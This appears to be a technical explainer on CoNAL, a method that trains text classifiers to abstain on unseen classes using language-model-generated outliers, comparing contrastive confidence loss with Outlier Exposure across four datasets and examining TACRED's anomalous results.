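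The most relevant evidence on style comes from *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), a study of opening paragraphs that language models wrote for *New York Times* headlines. It compared older base models, trained only to continue text, with newer models also trained to follow instructions. The newer models used less varied grammar and vocabulary and included fewer names, dates and measurements. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' text and 35% to 39% of the older models', but only 1% to 4% of the newer models'. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the newer models received explicit instructions to write a paragraph of several sentences.

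Every generated outlier is machine-written and every training story is human-written, so a classifier could learn to reduce its confidence on the outliers by recognising machine-written prose. That wouldn't help with a business story written by a journalist. The problem may be smaller for CoNAL than it would be with a newer model given only instructions, because GPT-J is a base model and its prompts contain real stories to imitate. Even so, some of GPT-J's stories contain signs that they were generated. One headline ends with "YouTube", and the iPhone story describes a product that didn't exist in 2004, when the hotel story appeared.

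*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) avoids much of the loss of variety by having a model rewrite real texts, which produced a collection slightly more diverse than the original. This method can't be used for a missing class because there are no real examples to rewrite, and rewriting stories from known classes would have the same weakness as ODIST.

Studies differ on how well classifiers trained entirely on synthetic text perform. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used several open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to write film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Classifiers trained on these reviews were 38% to 43% accurate, compared with 58% for those trained on human reviews. Across their tasks, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed, partly because much of it was repetitive. By contrast,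 *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found a gap of at most 2% between synthetic and human data in its tests with Gemma and Qwen.

CoNAL needs less from synthetic text than either study, because real training data still teach the known classes. The generated stories only have to teach the classifier where to be less confident. A newer generator would probably produce fewer stories from known classes, but it would take a separate test to tell whether the classifier had learned about new subjects or only about machine-written style. One possible test is to have the same generator write stories for the known classes and check that the classifier stays confident on them.

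## Why compare confidences instead of forcing them to the minimum?

About half of the news stories that GPT-J wrote as outliers belonged to known classes. Outlier Exposure (OE) trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on each outlier, so it would teach the news classifier to be completely unsure about thousands of ordinary sports and world stories. Xu and colleagues expected this to do damage, so they replaced OE with a contrastive confidence loss (CCL), which penalises the classifier only when it is more confident on a generated example than on a real training example. CCL tolerates mistakes in the generated data much better, but OE works better when the outliers are real.

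### The loss on four examples

Write $c(x)$ for the classifier's MaxProb on a text $x$. The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}},\,x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\; c(x') - c(x))\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the training data. The second compares a generated example $x'$ with a training example $x$ and adds the amount by which the classifier's confidence on $x'$ exceeds its confidence on $x$, or zero if it doesn't. At each step, Xu and colleagues draw 40 training examples and 40 generated ones and average this term over all 1,600 pairs. Comparing every pair adds little computation because the network still processes only 80 texts. Training BERT for 5,000 steps took about half an hour on one graphics card, twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. They chose $\lambda = 1$ arbitrarily, without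 tuning it.

Suppose a batch has just two examples of each kind. The classifier's confidence is 0.95 and 0.60 on the training examples, and 0.90 and 0.55 on the generated ones. These are the penalties for the four pairs:

| | Generated, 0.90 | Generated, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training, 0.95** | 0 | 0 |
| **Training, 0.60** | 0.30 | 0 |

The average is 0.075. The classifier can reduce it by becoming less confident on the first generated example or more confident on the second training example, and changing either confidence by the same amount reduces the loss equally. Lowering the confidence on the generated example at 0.55 would not reduce the loss.

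With three known classes and the remaining probability split evenly, the OE losses on the same two generated examples are 2.03 and 1.19. The minimum is 1.10, so OE keeps lowering both confidences until every class has a probability of 33.3%. If the example with confidence 0.55 is really a World story that GPT-J wrote by mistake, CCL leaves the classifier's preference for World alone, while OE trains the classifier to drop it.

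CCL's ranking term can raise confidence in a wrong answer, because $c(x)$ is the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to. If the classifier gives a Sports story from the training set 60% for World, the ranking term may push World higher still. But cross-entropy pushes the World logit down with a strength of 0.60, while the ranking term pushes it up with a strength of at most 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Cross-entropy also outweighs the ranking term on any other training example the classifier gets wrong when $\lambda = 1$, because $c(1-c)$ is always smaller than $c$.

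### A version of AUROC that a network can train on

In the example, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75% and the share of wrongly ordered pairs is 25%. In general, the share of wrongly ordered pairs, with ties counting half, is one minus the AUROC, and *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) uses this relationship.

A network can't learn from that share directly, because lowering a confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 usually leaves the order unchanged and so doesn't show the training algorithm which way to adjust the weights. CCL replaces the count with the size of each violation, so the wrong pair adds 0.30 instead of 1. This is a hinge loss, meaning that it is flat on one side of a point and slopes on the other. Apart from the cross-entropy term, CCL therefore trains the classifier towards a higher AUROC, measured on the generated examples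 instead of real novel ones.

The idea has a forerunner in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Its authors also trained an image model that estimates how probable a picture is, and there they used a pairwise loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; n + \text{nll}(x) - \text{nll}(x')\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels and nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for pictures to which the model assigns lower probability. The loss reaches zero only when the outlier's nll exceeds the familiar picture's by a margin of at least $n$. The average AUROC across eight sets of foreign images rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. CCL applies the same kind of comparison to a classifier's confidence, but without the margin.

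### What the missing margin permits

Suppose a classifier labels all its training examples correctly and gives every text 100% confidence. Its cross-entropy is zero. The ranking term is also zero, because every training example ties in confidence with every generated one. The classifier therefore has the lowest possible loss, but its AUROC is 50% and it never abstains.

Gao and Zhou proved that a convex pairwise loss can guarantee the best possible AUROC, given unlimited data, only if separating a tied pair in the right direction lowers the loss. That separation doesn't lower CCL's ranking term. Adding a margin wouldn't be enough to secure the guarantee, because they show that the standard hinge loss with a margin of 1 also lacks it. The logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the gap between the two scores, does have the guarantee. These theorems apply only loosely to CCL, because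 they assume unbounded scores and a ranking loss used alone.

In practice, cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training examples differ in confidence and CCL can use those differences. A generated example with higher confidence than 30 of the 40 training examples in a batch gets three times as strong a downward push as one that outranks 10. The push stops once the generated example falls below all 40, even if the gap is only 0.001, which may be too small to hold on new text.

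Xu and colleagues plotted confidence on 50 known and 50 novel test examples for each version of their datasets. Training with CCL lowered confidence on novel examples by widely varying amounts, and on known examples slightly. Training with OE gave nearly all the novel examples about the same very low confidence, but some known examples ended up with even lower confidence.

CCL has no margin, which helps when the novel set contains mistakes. If GPT-J accidentally generates a Sports story and the classifier is exactly as confident on it as on real Sports stories, CCL adds no penalty, whereas a loss with a margin would.

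### Why mislabelled outliers shouldn't change the answers

On TREC-10, OE with generated examples cut accuracy on the known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%, while CCL kept it at 96.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to known-class questions in the novel set, but with unlimited data such questions would not change the classifier's answers.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the output that minimises OE's loss on each input. Writing $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the distribution of the novel set, it is

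$$p^*_y(x) = r(x)\,P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The output is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight depends on how common the text is in the training data compared with the novel set.

Neither paper works out what happens when known classes contaminate the novel set, but it follows from this formula. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the novel set has the same distribution as the training data, and the rest never looks like a known class. For a text from a known class, $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ is then $\rho P_{\text{in}}(x)$, so

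$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\rho}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and half of the novel set contaminated, as in the AGNews audit, $r$ is 2/3. Here is what happens to two stories when there are three known classes:

| Story | True probabilities | OE's best output |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly Sports | 100%, 0%, 0% | 77.8%, 11.1%, 11.1% |
| World or Sci/Tech | 55%, 45%, 0% | 47.8%, 41.1%, 11.1% |

Confidence falls, but the top class stays the same in both rows. This is true for any mix of outliers, because OE adds the same amount to every class. The size of the novel set doesn't matter either, since the formula contains only its distribution.

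Contamination could still spoil the ranking of confidences if it affects some classes more than others. Each TREC-10 experiment has four known classes. Suppose one kind of question is so common in the novel set that $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ is twice $P_{\text{in}}(x)$. A perfectly clear question of that kind would then get only 50% confidence, while a clear question that never occurs in the novel set would keep 100%.

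The corresponding result for CCL follows from a theorem about ranking with mislabelled examples in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019). If the true AUROC is $A$, the AUROC measured on the contaminated novel set is $(1-\rho)A + \rho/2$. If half of the outliers were mislabelled ($\rho = 1/2$), a classifier with a true AUROC of 90% would score 70%, and a perfect one would score 75%. But the classifier with the highest true AUROC would still have the highest measured AUROC, so ranking is still a sensible goal.

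CCL uses the size of each violation instead of a count, which adds one more term. With the same contamination, its ranking term becomes

$$(1-\rho)\times(\text{its value on clean outliers}) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|c(x_1) - c(x_2)\big|$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two random texts from known classes. The mislabelled outliers therefore penalise differences in confidence *among* known texts. If the classifier gives them all 99%, this penalty is zero. OE's penalty on the same texts is smallest at $1/K$, which directly conflicts with cross-entropy.

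This tolerance may have a drawback. A story that could go under World or Sci/Tech should get lower confidence than a clear one, because the classifier is more likely to mislabel it, but the extra term discourages this difference in confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the extra term becomes a constant for "symmetric" losses, where the penalties for gaps of $t$ and $-t$ always add up to the same number. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^t)$, is symmetric and also favours separating tied pairs. It would be a natural replacement for the hinge in CCL, but Xu and colleagues compared CCL only with OE.

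### Why accuracy falls anyway

If OE does not change the best possible classifier's answers, the 25-point loss on TREC-10 must come from limited data or imperfect training. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real networks may approach the theoretical optimum extremely slowly.

A likely explanation is that the derivation assumes enough data for known-class texts to appear in stable proportions in both the training and generated sets. TREC-10 has only about 2,800 training questions per experiment, compared with 100,000 generated ones. Over 5,000 steps, the classifier is trained on each real question about 70 times and each generated question about twice. It can memorise the 2,800 labels and learn to give nearly equal probabilities to everything else, including thousands of generated questions from known classes. A new test question has not been memorised, so it gets nearly equal probabilities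 too. With outputs such as 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, a tiny error can change the answer.

Three further experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation:

- **More contamination.** They built novel sets for TREC-10 from real questions, mixing held-out novel classes with known ones. As the share of known-class questions rose, accuracy fell with OE and stayed stable with CCL. No machine-written text was involved, so contamination alone can cause the damage.
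- **More outliers.** They varied the number of generated TREC-10 questions from zero to 100,000. With OE, both accuracy and AUROC got worse once there were more than 100, and they fell quickly when the novel set outgrew the training set. With CCL, accuracy held and detection kept improving.
- **Fewer training examples.** They kept 100,000 generated news stories but trained on small samples of AGNews. OE reduced accuracy by about 35 points with 30 training stories and by more than 25 points with 300. CCL's loss was under 10 points and disappeared by 1,000 stories.

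The second experiment is especially informative, because a larger novel set with the same share of mistakes wouldn't change the theoretical optimum.

Research on mislabelled images shows a similar dependence on the amount of clean data. For a text from a known class, OE's loss equals the average cross-entropy over labels picked at random, so known-class texts that contaminate the novel set act like randomly labelled training examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled examples to a training set of handwritten digits. A network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Given enough correct labels, it could pass 90% even at a ratio of 100 to 1.

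They also found that randomly labelled pictures from other classes did only about half as much harm as randomly labelled pictures from the known classes. This is consistent with the view that a genuinely novel outlier harms accuracy less than a mislabelled one. The comparison with OE is imperfect, though, because OE weights the training set and the novel set equally, regardless of their sizes.

The drop in accuracy on TREC-10 means the classifier probably wasn't relying mainly on style to spot generated examples. If it had only learned to recognise machine-written prose, and did so reliably, it would have stayed confident on the human-written test questions and its accuracy would hardly have changed. But TREC-10 contains only short questions, and style could still be a main clue in longer texts such as news stories.

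### Results on all four datasets

TREC-10 is by far the smallest of the four datasets, and the comparison is much closer on the others:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no outliers | Accuracy, CCL | Accuracy, OE | AUROC, CCL | AUROC, OE | AUAC, CCL | AUAC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 74.2% | 94.3% | 83.6% |
| AGNews | 96.1% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
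| Emotion | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| TACRED | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 50.9% | 53.5% | 91.1% | 91.3% |

CCL's average AUAC is 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for OE. Without TREC-10, CCL averages 91.7% and OE 91.4%, and OE has the higher average AUROC, at 76.7% against 75.6%. So CCL's main advantage in these experiments is that it avoids OE's severe failure on TREC-10, a small dataset.

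On AGNews, OE detected novel classes better than CCL did, even though about half of the generated stories were mislabelled. With fewer than 3,000 training stories, an OE classifier detected novel classes less well than one trained without outliers, but with 10,000 or more, it did better than one trained with CCL. A large training set seems to supply enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, as the theory predicts. OE still lost a little accuracy, which may be why its AUAC was no better than CCL's.

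### Real outliers reverse the ranking

Xu and colleagues also trained both losses on two novel sets that contain few or no mislabelled examples. One consists of Wikipedia text, and the other of real, held-out examples of the classes that appear at test time. A developer would rarely have such examples, but they show what each loss can do with ideal outliers. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

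| Novel set | Accuracy, CCL | Accuracy, OE | AUROC, CCL | AUROC, OE | AUAC, CCL | AUAC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 96.3% | 96.3% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Generated examples | 96.3% | 89.5% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Real novel-class examples | 95.8% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

(The paper gives 74.1% for CCL's average AUROC with Wikipedia text, but its scores for the four datasets average 73.7%.)

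OE was at least as good as CCL with both clean novel sets and caused no unusual loss of accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same with images, where OE with a broad collection of photographs changed accuracy by 0.1 points or less on two standard datasets.

With real novel-class examples, OE's AUROC was almost nine points higher than CCL's. TACRED accounts for three-quarters of that lead, with 89.0% for OE and 63.1% for CCL. On the other three datasets, OE averaged 99.2% and CCL 96.3%. CCL's lack of a margin probably explains much of the difference. OE lowers an outlier's confidence as far as it can, while CCL stops once the outlier ranks just below the training examples. On a difficult dataset, such a small gap may close on new text.

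AUROC ignores the labels, so a high score could hide a loss of accuracy. *OpenAUC* (2022) proposes a measure that counts a pair as correct only if the known example outranks the novel one *and* gets the right label. This measure can't exceed the accuracy or the AUROC, or fall below their sum minus 100%. These limits settle two of the comparisons. With real outliers, OE would average at least 92.6% and CCL at most 88.0%. With generated outliers on TREC-10, CCL would score at least 87.2% and OE at most 71.3%. On AGNews with generated outliers, the ranges overlap, so either loss could be ahead.

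### Choosing a loss

CCL is safer when nobody has checked the generated examples and the training set is small, roughly below 3,000 examples based on the AGNews results. OE is better if people have confirmed that the outliers belong to no known class, for example by labelling requests that an assistant has already failed to handle. With more than about 10,000 training examples and unchecked outliers, OE may detect novel classes better but be slightly less accurate. These figures come from one dataset with broad classes, and a classifier with 150 narrow classes would probably need more training examples.

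Developers can check for the worst outcome without novel examples. The damage OE did on TREC-10 would have been obvious from its accuracy on held-out questions from known classes. Measuring how much better OE detects novel classes is harder because it requires real examples of them.

OE may also cause a problem that such a check would miss. Li and colleagues found that an image classifier trained with OE was less accurate on known classes when the images differed from the training data. In text, this could affect a film-review classifier that later receives book reviews. Xu and colleagues tested only novel classes, so their results don't show whether CCL has the same problem.

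Another option is to clean the novel set and then use OE. *RODEO* (2025) does this for generated images. It uses a separate model to score how closely each image matches the known classes and discards those that match too well. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) discusses earlier methods that use clustering to pick known-class images out of a mixed collection. The number of outliers that remain will vary by application, and *AP-OOD* (2026) argues that detectors should be able to use however many are available.

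A different design would keep the outliers out of the training of the class probabilities. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that making one classifier handle many kinds of outliers can reduce its accuracy, particularly when they resemble the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a network with one extra output that estimates whether an input is familiar. Only that output trains on the outliers, while the class outputs train on the labelled data with ordinary cross-entropy. The confidence score is the probability that the input is familiar multiplied by the highest class probability. At the usual 95% threshold, this network accepted an average of 16.0% of foreign images on an image dataset with 10 classes, compared with 15.2% for OE, and 33.0% on one with 100 classes, compared with 35.0% for OE. With this design, mislabelled outliers could affect the classifier's answers only through the layers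 that the outputs share. That might protect accuracy on a dataset like TREC-10 while still pushing confidence on real outliers as low as OE does, but the experiments used clean outliers and no text.

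## How much does training on generated examples help, and where does it fail?

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, CoNAL raised the average AUAC from 89.3% to 92.3% and the average AUROC from 71.1% to 79.4%, while accuracy on known classes changed by no more than 0.2 points on any dataset. Naming the missing classes, the method's most distinctive step, accounted for less than a fifth of either gain. On TACRED, the classifier still couldn't distinguish inputs from unseen classes from those from known ones.

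### Fourteen splits of four datasets

Xu and colleagues used 14 splits of four public datasets, each with at least one class held out as novel. AGNews has four splits, each with a different class held out. Emotion also has four, after they discarded two small classes, love and surprise. TREC-10 has five, after they discarded the small abbreviation class. TACRED has one split, in which the classifier learns the six largest classes and the other 35 are novel.

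BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, was trained on each split with five random seeds. The overall averages give each dataset equal weight, so TACRED's one split counts as much as all five TREC-10 splits combined. If TACRED were excluded, training on generated examples would raise the average AUROC from 79.3% to 88.9%, a larger gain than the published one.

### What each ingredient adds

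To find out which parts of the method matter, Xu and colleagues trained with CCL on several kinds of outliers. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Outliers | AUAC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 89.3% | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 90.3% | 73.7% |
| Zero-shot: GPT-J gets only an instruction | 90.8% | 74.6% |
| Few-shot: GPT-J also sees one real example per known class | 91.8% | 77.9% |
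| CoNAL: GPT-J also gets the name of a possible missing class | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-J gets the name of the true missing class | 92.7% | 80.6% |
| Real examples of the missing class | 94.8% | 88.0% |

Zero-shot text, generated from an instruction such as "Generate a news headline", was only slightly more useful than Wikipedia text. Showing GPT-J real examples raised AUAC by another 1.0 points and AUROC by another 3.3. Naming the missing classes added about half as much, 0.5 points of AUAC and 1.5 of AUROC.

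The benefit of naming classes also varied. It raised AUAC by 0.8 points on TREC-10 and AGNews, 0.3 on TACRED and 0.1 on Emotion. The standard errors of the underlying scores were between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the gain on Emotion is indistinguishable from zero. Skipping the label step would therefore reduce AUAC only slightly on some tasks, but the step takes so little effort that there is hardly any reason to skip it.

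Guessing the missing class correctly would not have helped much either. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-J just the missing class's true name, the scores rose by only 0.4 and 1.2 points. Replacing GPT-J's text with real examples added another 2.1 and 7.4 points. The quality of the examples is therefore the larger remaining problem, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-J's text often doesn't match the label it was given.

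A better generator probably couldn't close that gap completely, because the real examples come from the same source as the test examples and so match them in style, length and typical subjects as well as in class. CoNAL improves on ordinary fine-tuning by about half as much as training on the real examples does (3.0 versus 5.5 points for the AUAC, and 8.3 versus 16.9 for the AUROC).

### The headline gains

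In the abstract, Xu and colleagues report that CoNAL improves on earlier methods by an average of 2.3 points in AUAC and 5.5 in AUROC. Each gain is measured against the strongest earlier method on that metric, which was contrastive training with the Mahalanobis distance for AUAC (90.0%) and kFolden for AUROC (73.9%). This is a stricter test than comparing CoNAL with one method on both metrics. Against kFolden alone, for example, the gains would be 3.6 and 5.5 points.

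But in the same tables, Outlier Exposure with Wikipedia text, which is essentially the 2018 method, averaged 90.7% AUAC and 74.6% AUROC, higher than either of the two. Xu and colleagues treat it as a variation on the choice of outliers, not as the best prior method. CoNAL's advantage over it is smaller, at 1.6 points of AUAC and 4.8 of AUROC.

Their main tables also omit a useful comparison with an ordinary fine-tuned classifier that uses a distance score instead of MaxProb. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that this change alone raised AUROC on novel classes by 11 to 12 points with RoBERTa, and it requires no generated text. The gain might be smaller here, since even contrastive training with the Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than two points, but a distance score is still worth trying before CoNAL.

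### Results by dataset

The averages hide large differences:

| Dataset | AUAC, ordinary | AUAC, better of kFolden and contrastive | AUAC, CoNAL | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CoNAL | AUROC, CCL with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 89.2% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 76.6% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| AGNews | 87.9% | 87.0% | 90.5% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Emotion | 90.3% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 98.8% |
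| TACRED | 89.6% | 88.8% | 91.1% | 46.3% | 50.9% | 63.1% |

CoNAL's largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was on TREC-10, but kFolden achieved most of that gain too. Ordinary fine-tuning also varied more between runs on this small dataset, with a standard error of 4.4 AUROC points compared with 0.6 for CoNAL. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding bad training runs.

On AGNews, CoNAL raised AUAC by 2.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while both earlier methods lowered it. If the four classes are equally common in the test set, a quarter of the stories are novel and a perfect ranking would score about 95.7%. CoNAL would then close a third of the gap between the ordinary classifier and that score. When a novel story was compared with a known one, the ordinary classifier was more confident on the novel story almost one time in four, and CoNAL reduced this to about one in six. A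 threshold on the CoNAL classifier's confidence would still let through many business stories or reject many known ones.

### Why TACRED resists

On TACRED, CoNAL raised the AUROC from 46.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. Less relevant outliers lowered it, to 45.2% with Wikipedia text and 44.2% with zero-shot text.

TACRED also gives the type of each subject and object, such as person or city, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies too heavily on these types. If the only known relation between an organisation and a person is "top members/employees", the classifier may learn that this pair of types always means that relation. It may then confidently apply that label to a sentence about a company's founder, even though "founded by" is a separate relation that it never saw.

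The dataset lends itself to this shortcut. Each relation applies only to particular types of subject and object, and only 27 pairs of types have candidate relations, according to *Re-TACRED* (2021). *TACRED Revisited* (2020) explains that the crowd workers who labelled the sentences saw only the relations compatible with the types in each sentence. However, Xu and colleagues offer the shortcut as a hypothesis. A more basic question is which classes the classifier was trained to recognise.

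### How many TACRED inputs were novel?

As calculated earlier, the ordinary classifier could not have reached an AUAC of 89.6% if about 80% of the inputs were novel, as the paper reports. Outlier Exposure reached 96.2% with real novel examples, which is possible only if at most about 21% of the inputs were novel.

The ordinary classifier's near-chance AUROC led to an estimate of roughly a tenth or less, which a closer calculation can narrow. If novel sentences occur evenly throughout the ranking, they reduce accuracy by the same proportion at every coverage, and

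$$\text{AUAC} \approx (1 - \text{novel share}) \times \text{AUAC on known classes alone}.$$

With an accuracy of 95%, the last factor lies between 95.0% (random confidence) and 99.9% (perfect ranking). An AUAC of 89.6% then implies a novel share between 5.7% and 10.3%. Because the AUROC is slightly below 50%, the true limits on this share are probably a little lower, though they would be higher if the novel sentences were concentrated in the middle of the ranking. The best estimate is roughly 5% to 10%.

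The 80% figure probably comes from TACRED's "no relation" class, which is for sentences that express none of the dataset's 41 relations. According to *Noise in Relation Classification Dataset TACRED* (2023), this class accounts for 12,184 of the 15,509 sentences in the standard test set, or 78.6%. Xu and colleagues write "This is the largest class" right after describing the six known and 35 novel classes, without having named a single class. The sentence would make sense if "this" originally referred to "no relation".

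They don't explain how they treated "no relation", but there are only three possibilities. The novel shares below combine the class sizes in *Beyond the Numbers* (2024) with the total of 106,264 sentences in *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (2020):

| Treatment of "no relation" | Novel share | Highest possible AUAC at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
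| One of the six known classes | 10% | 99% |
| Left out of the experiment | 46% | 86% |
| Novel | 89% | 34% |

Only the first possibility is compatible with an AUAC of 89.6%, and its novel share of 10% agrees with the estimate from the scores. Another clue is kFolden's accuracy on the known classes, which was 88.3% with a standard error of 0.0. If "no relation" was a known class, it made up 88.5% of known-class sentences, so kFolden may have given that answer every time.

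The class counts don't match, because TACRED has 42 classes including "no relation", which would leave 36 novel ones instead of 35. These shares are calculated for the whole dataset, and the test set may differ somewhat. Anyone can settle the question by running the code that Xu and colleagues released.

### When "none of these" is already a class

If "no relation" was a known class, that would explain the poor AUROC. The classifier had trained on tens of thousands of "no relation" sentences, which fit none of the other known relations, so it could confidently assign a novel relation to that class too. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) reports that models trained on TACRED seem to default to "no relation" when given unexpected pairs of entities.

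This explanation is compatible with the shortcut that Xu and colleagues suspect. "Religion" is one of the small relations, so it would have been novel. Without it, the only training sentences that link a person to a religion are labelled "no relation". A classifier that relies on entity types would learn that this pair always means "no relation", and would give that label with high confidence to a sentence that states someone's religion.

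Whether this answer is a mistake is debatable. For a system that looks for five relations, "no relation" is a reasonable response to a sentence about a sixth, and a user might be satisfied with it. The AUAC and AUROC still count every confident answer of this kind as a failure. TACRED's low AUROC may therefore be due more to the test, which penalises the classifier for using an option it was given, than to CoNAL.

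The same overlap could explain why training on real examples of the novel relations reduced accuracy on the known classes, a result that Xu and colleagues call curious. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.8% with CCL and 93.6% with Outlier Exposure, even though the real examples should have been free of mistakes. *Noise in Relation Classification Dataset TACRED* found that many sentences labelled "no relation" do express one of the 41 relations. Training the classifier to be less confident on novel relations would also make it less confident on those sentences, which count as known.

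### Larger classifiers

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with base and large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, a more recent pre-trained model. CoNAL improved the average AUAC of every classifier, but the gains were clearest for the base versions.

Larger classifiers were better at abstaining even without generated examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large reached an AUAC of about 92.1%, 2.8 points higher than BERT-base. BERT-base trained with CoNAL reached 92.3%, so a developer could get nearly the same improvement by switching to a larger model instead of generating examples.

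RoBERTa-base started slightly ahead of BERT-base, but the two performed about equally well after training with CoNAL. Xu and colleagues suggest that the generated examples compensated for BERT's smaller pre-training corpus. Both classifiers may also have learned about as much as they could from these examples, in which case better examples would matter more than a better starting model.

### Lower confidence alone doesn't help

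Label smoothing makes a classifier less confident with much less work, and it requires no outliers. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 100% for the correct class, while label smoothing aims slightly lower, for instance at 90%, and divides the rest among the other classes.

It reduced the average AUAC from 89.3% to 85.8% and the average AUROC from 71.1% to 67.4%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Only TREC-10 improved. The largest drop was on Emotion, where the AUROC fell from 85.0% to 75.1%.

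Since accuracy didn't change, label smoothing must have hurt how the classifier ranked its inputs by confidence. It probably did so by discouraging very high confidence even on the clearest known examples, which leaves less room between them and the novel ones. Abstention depends on that gap, and lowering confidence on every input doesn't create it, but training on CoNAL's outliers teaches the classifier which inputs to be less confident about.

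### What it costs

Nearly all of CoNAL's extra computation happens before deployment. The classifier keeps its original architecture, so it classifies text as quickly as it would after ordinary fine-tuning, while kFolden runs one network per known class on every input and RoBERTa-large needs more computation per text than BERT-base. For a classifier that handles a lot of traffic, a few hours of generation could easily take less total computation than running a larger model on every text.

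Those hours are for 100,000 examples, but 1,000 were enough to improve the AUAC on all four datasets and would take a few minutes at the same speed. Xu and colleagues consider training on such small sets nearly as efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. They used GPT-3 only for the labels because having it write the examples would have required many more paid requests.

### What a held-out class can stand in for

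Researchers still make most tests of this kind by hiding some classes during training. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes this practice for AGNews and two other topic datasets. Its major advantage is that known and novel texts come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed merely by recognising another website's style or a different text length. An improvement on AGNews is therefore good evidence that the classifier ranks business news lower, when that class is hidden, because of its topic.

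A class hidden during training differs from the new kinds of text a classifier meets in use. Dataset designers chose Business as a category because it was common, coherent and easy to distinguish from the others. A deployed news classifier is more likely to meet a mix of obituaries, recipes, corrections and subjects that nobody has named yet. Of the four datasets, only TACRED has many novel classes at once, and its results are hard to interpret for other reasons.

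New subjects also tend to start with few examples. Xu and colleagues excluded the classes love, surprise and abbreviation because they were too small to give statistically reliable results. This was sensible for measurement, but it means their experiments on Emotion and TREC-10 include no rare novel classes.

*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 960,000 texts in 12 languages, is designed to imitate the gradual arrival of topics. For each language, a classifier is trained on four topics and then tested three times, each time with more unseen topics. The order of arrival is still artificial, because the designers chose which existing categories, such as sport, health and technology, to treat as new.

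The test design also strongly affects the scores. On the English texts, the overall accuracy of a BERT classifier that never learned the new topics fell from 57.0% in the first test to 39.9% and then 28.5%. If all topics are equally common, the four known ones make up 57.1%, 40.0% and 28.6% of the texts in these tests, which contain 7, 10 and 14 topics. The classifier was therefore nearly perfect on known topics throughout, and its score fell only because the designers added more texts that it couldn't label correctly. Including so many texts on new topics may be useful for stress-testing, but it doesn't show how often a real classifier will meet a new topic.

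Tests on tasks where unknown classes arise naturally would complement these. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of authorship attribution, where the real author of a text may not be among the candidates. Another example is user requests that an assistant doesn't support. Xu and colleagues tested neither, so their results show only that CoNAL helps with omitted categories of a familiar kind. It is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to a live stream of inputs.

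### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent replication of CoNAL seems to have appeared by late 2026, so all the numbers for it come from the group that invented it. The survey *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes CoNAL alongside other methods that ask a language model about unseen classes, most of them designed for images. The closest later work is the study of synthetic outliers by Abbas and colleagues, but they don't cite CoNAL or compare their method with it.

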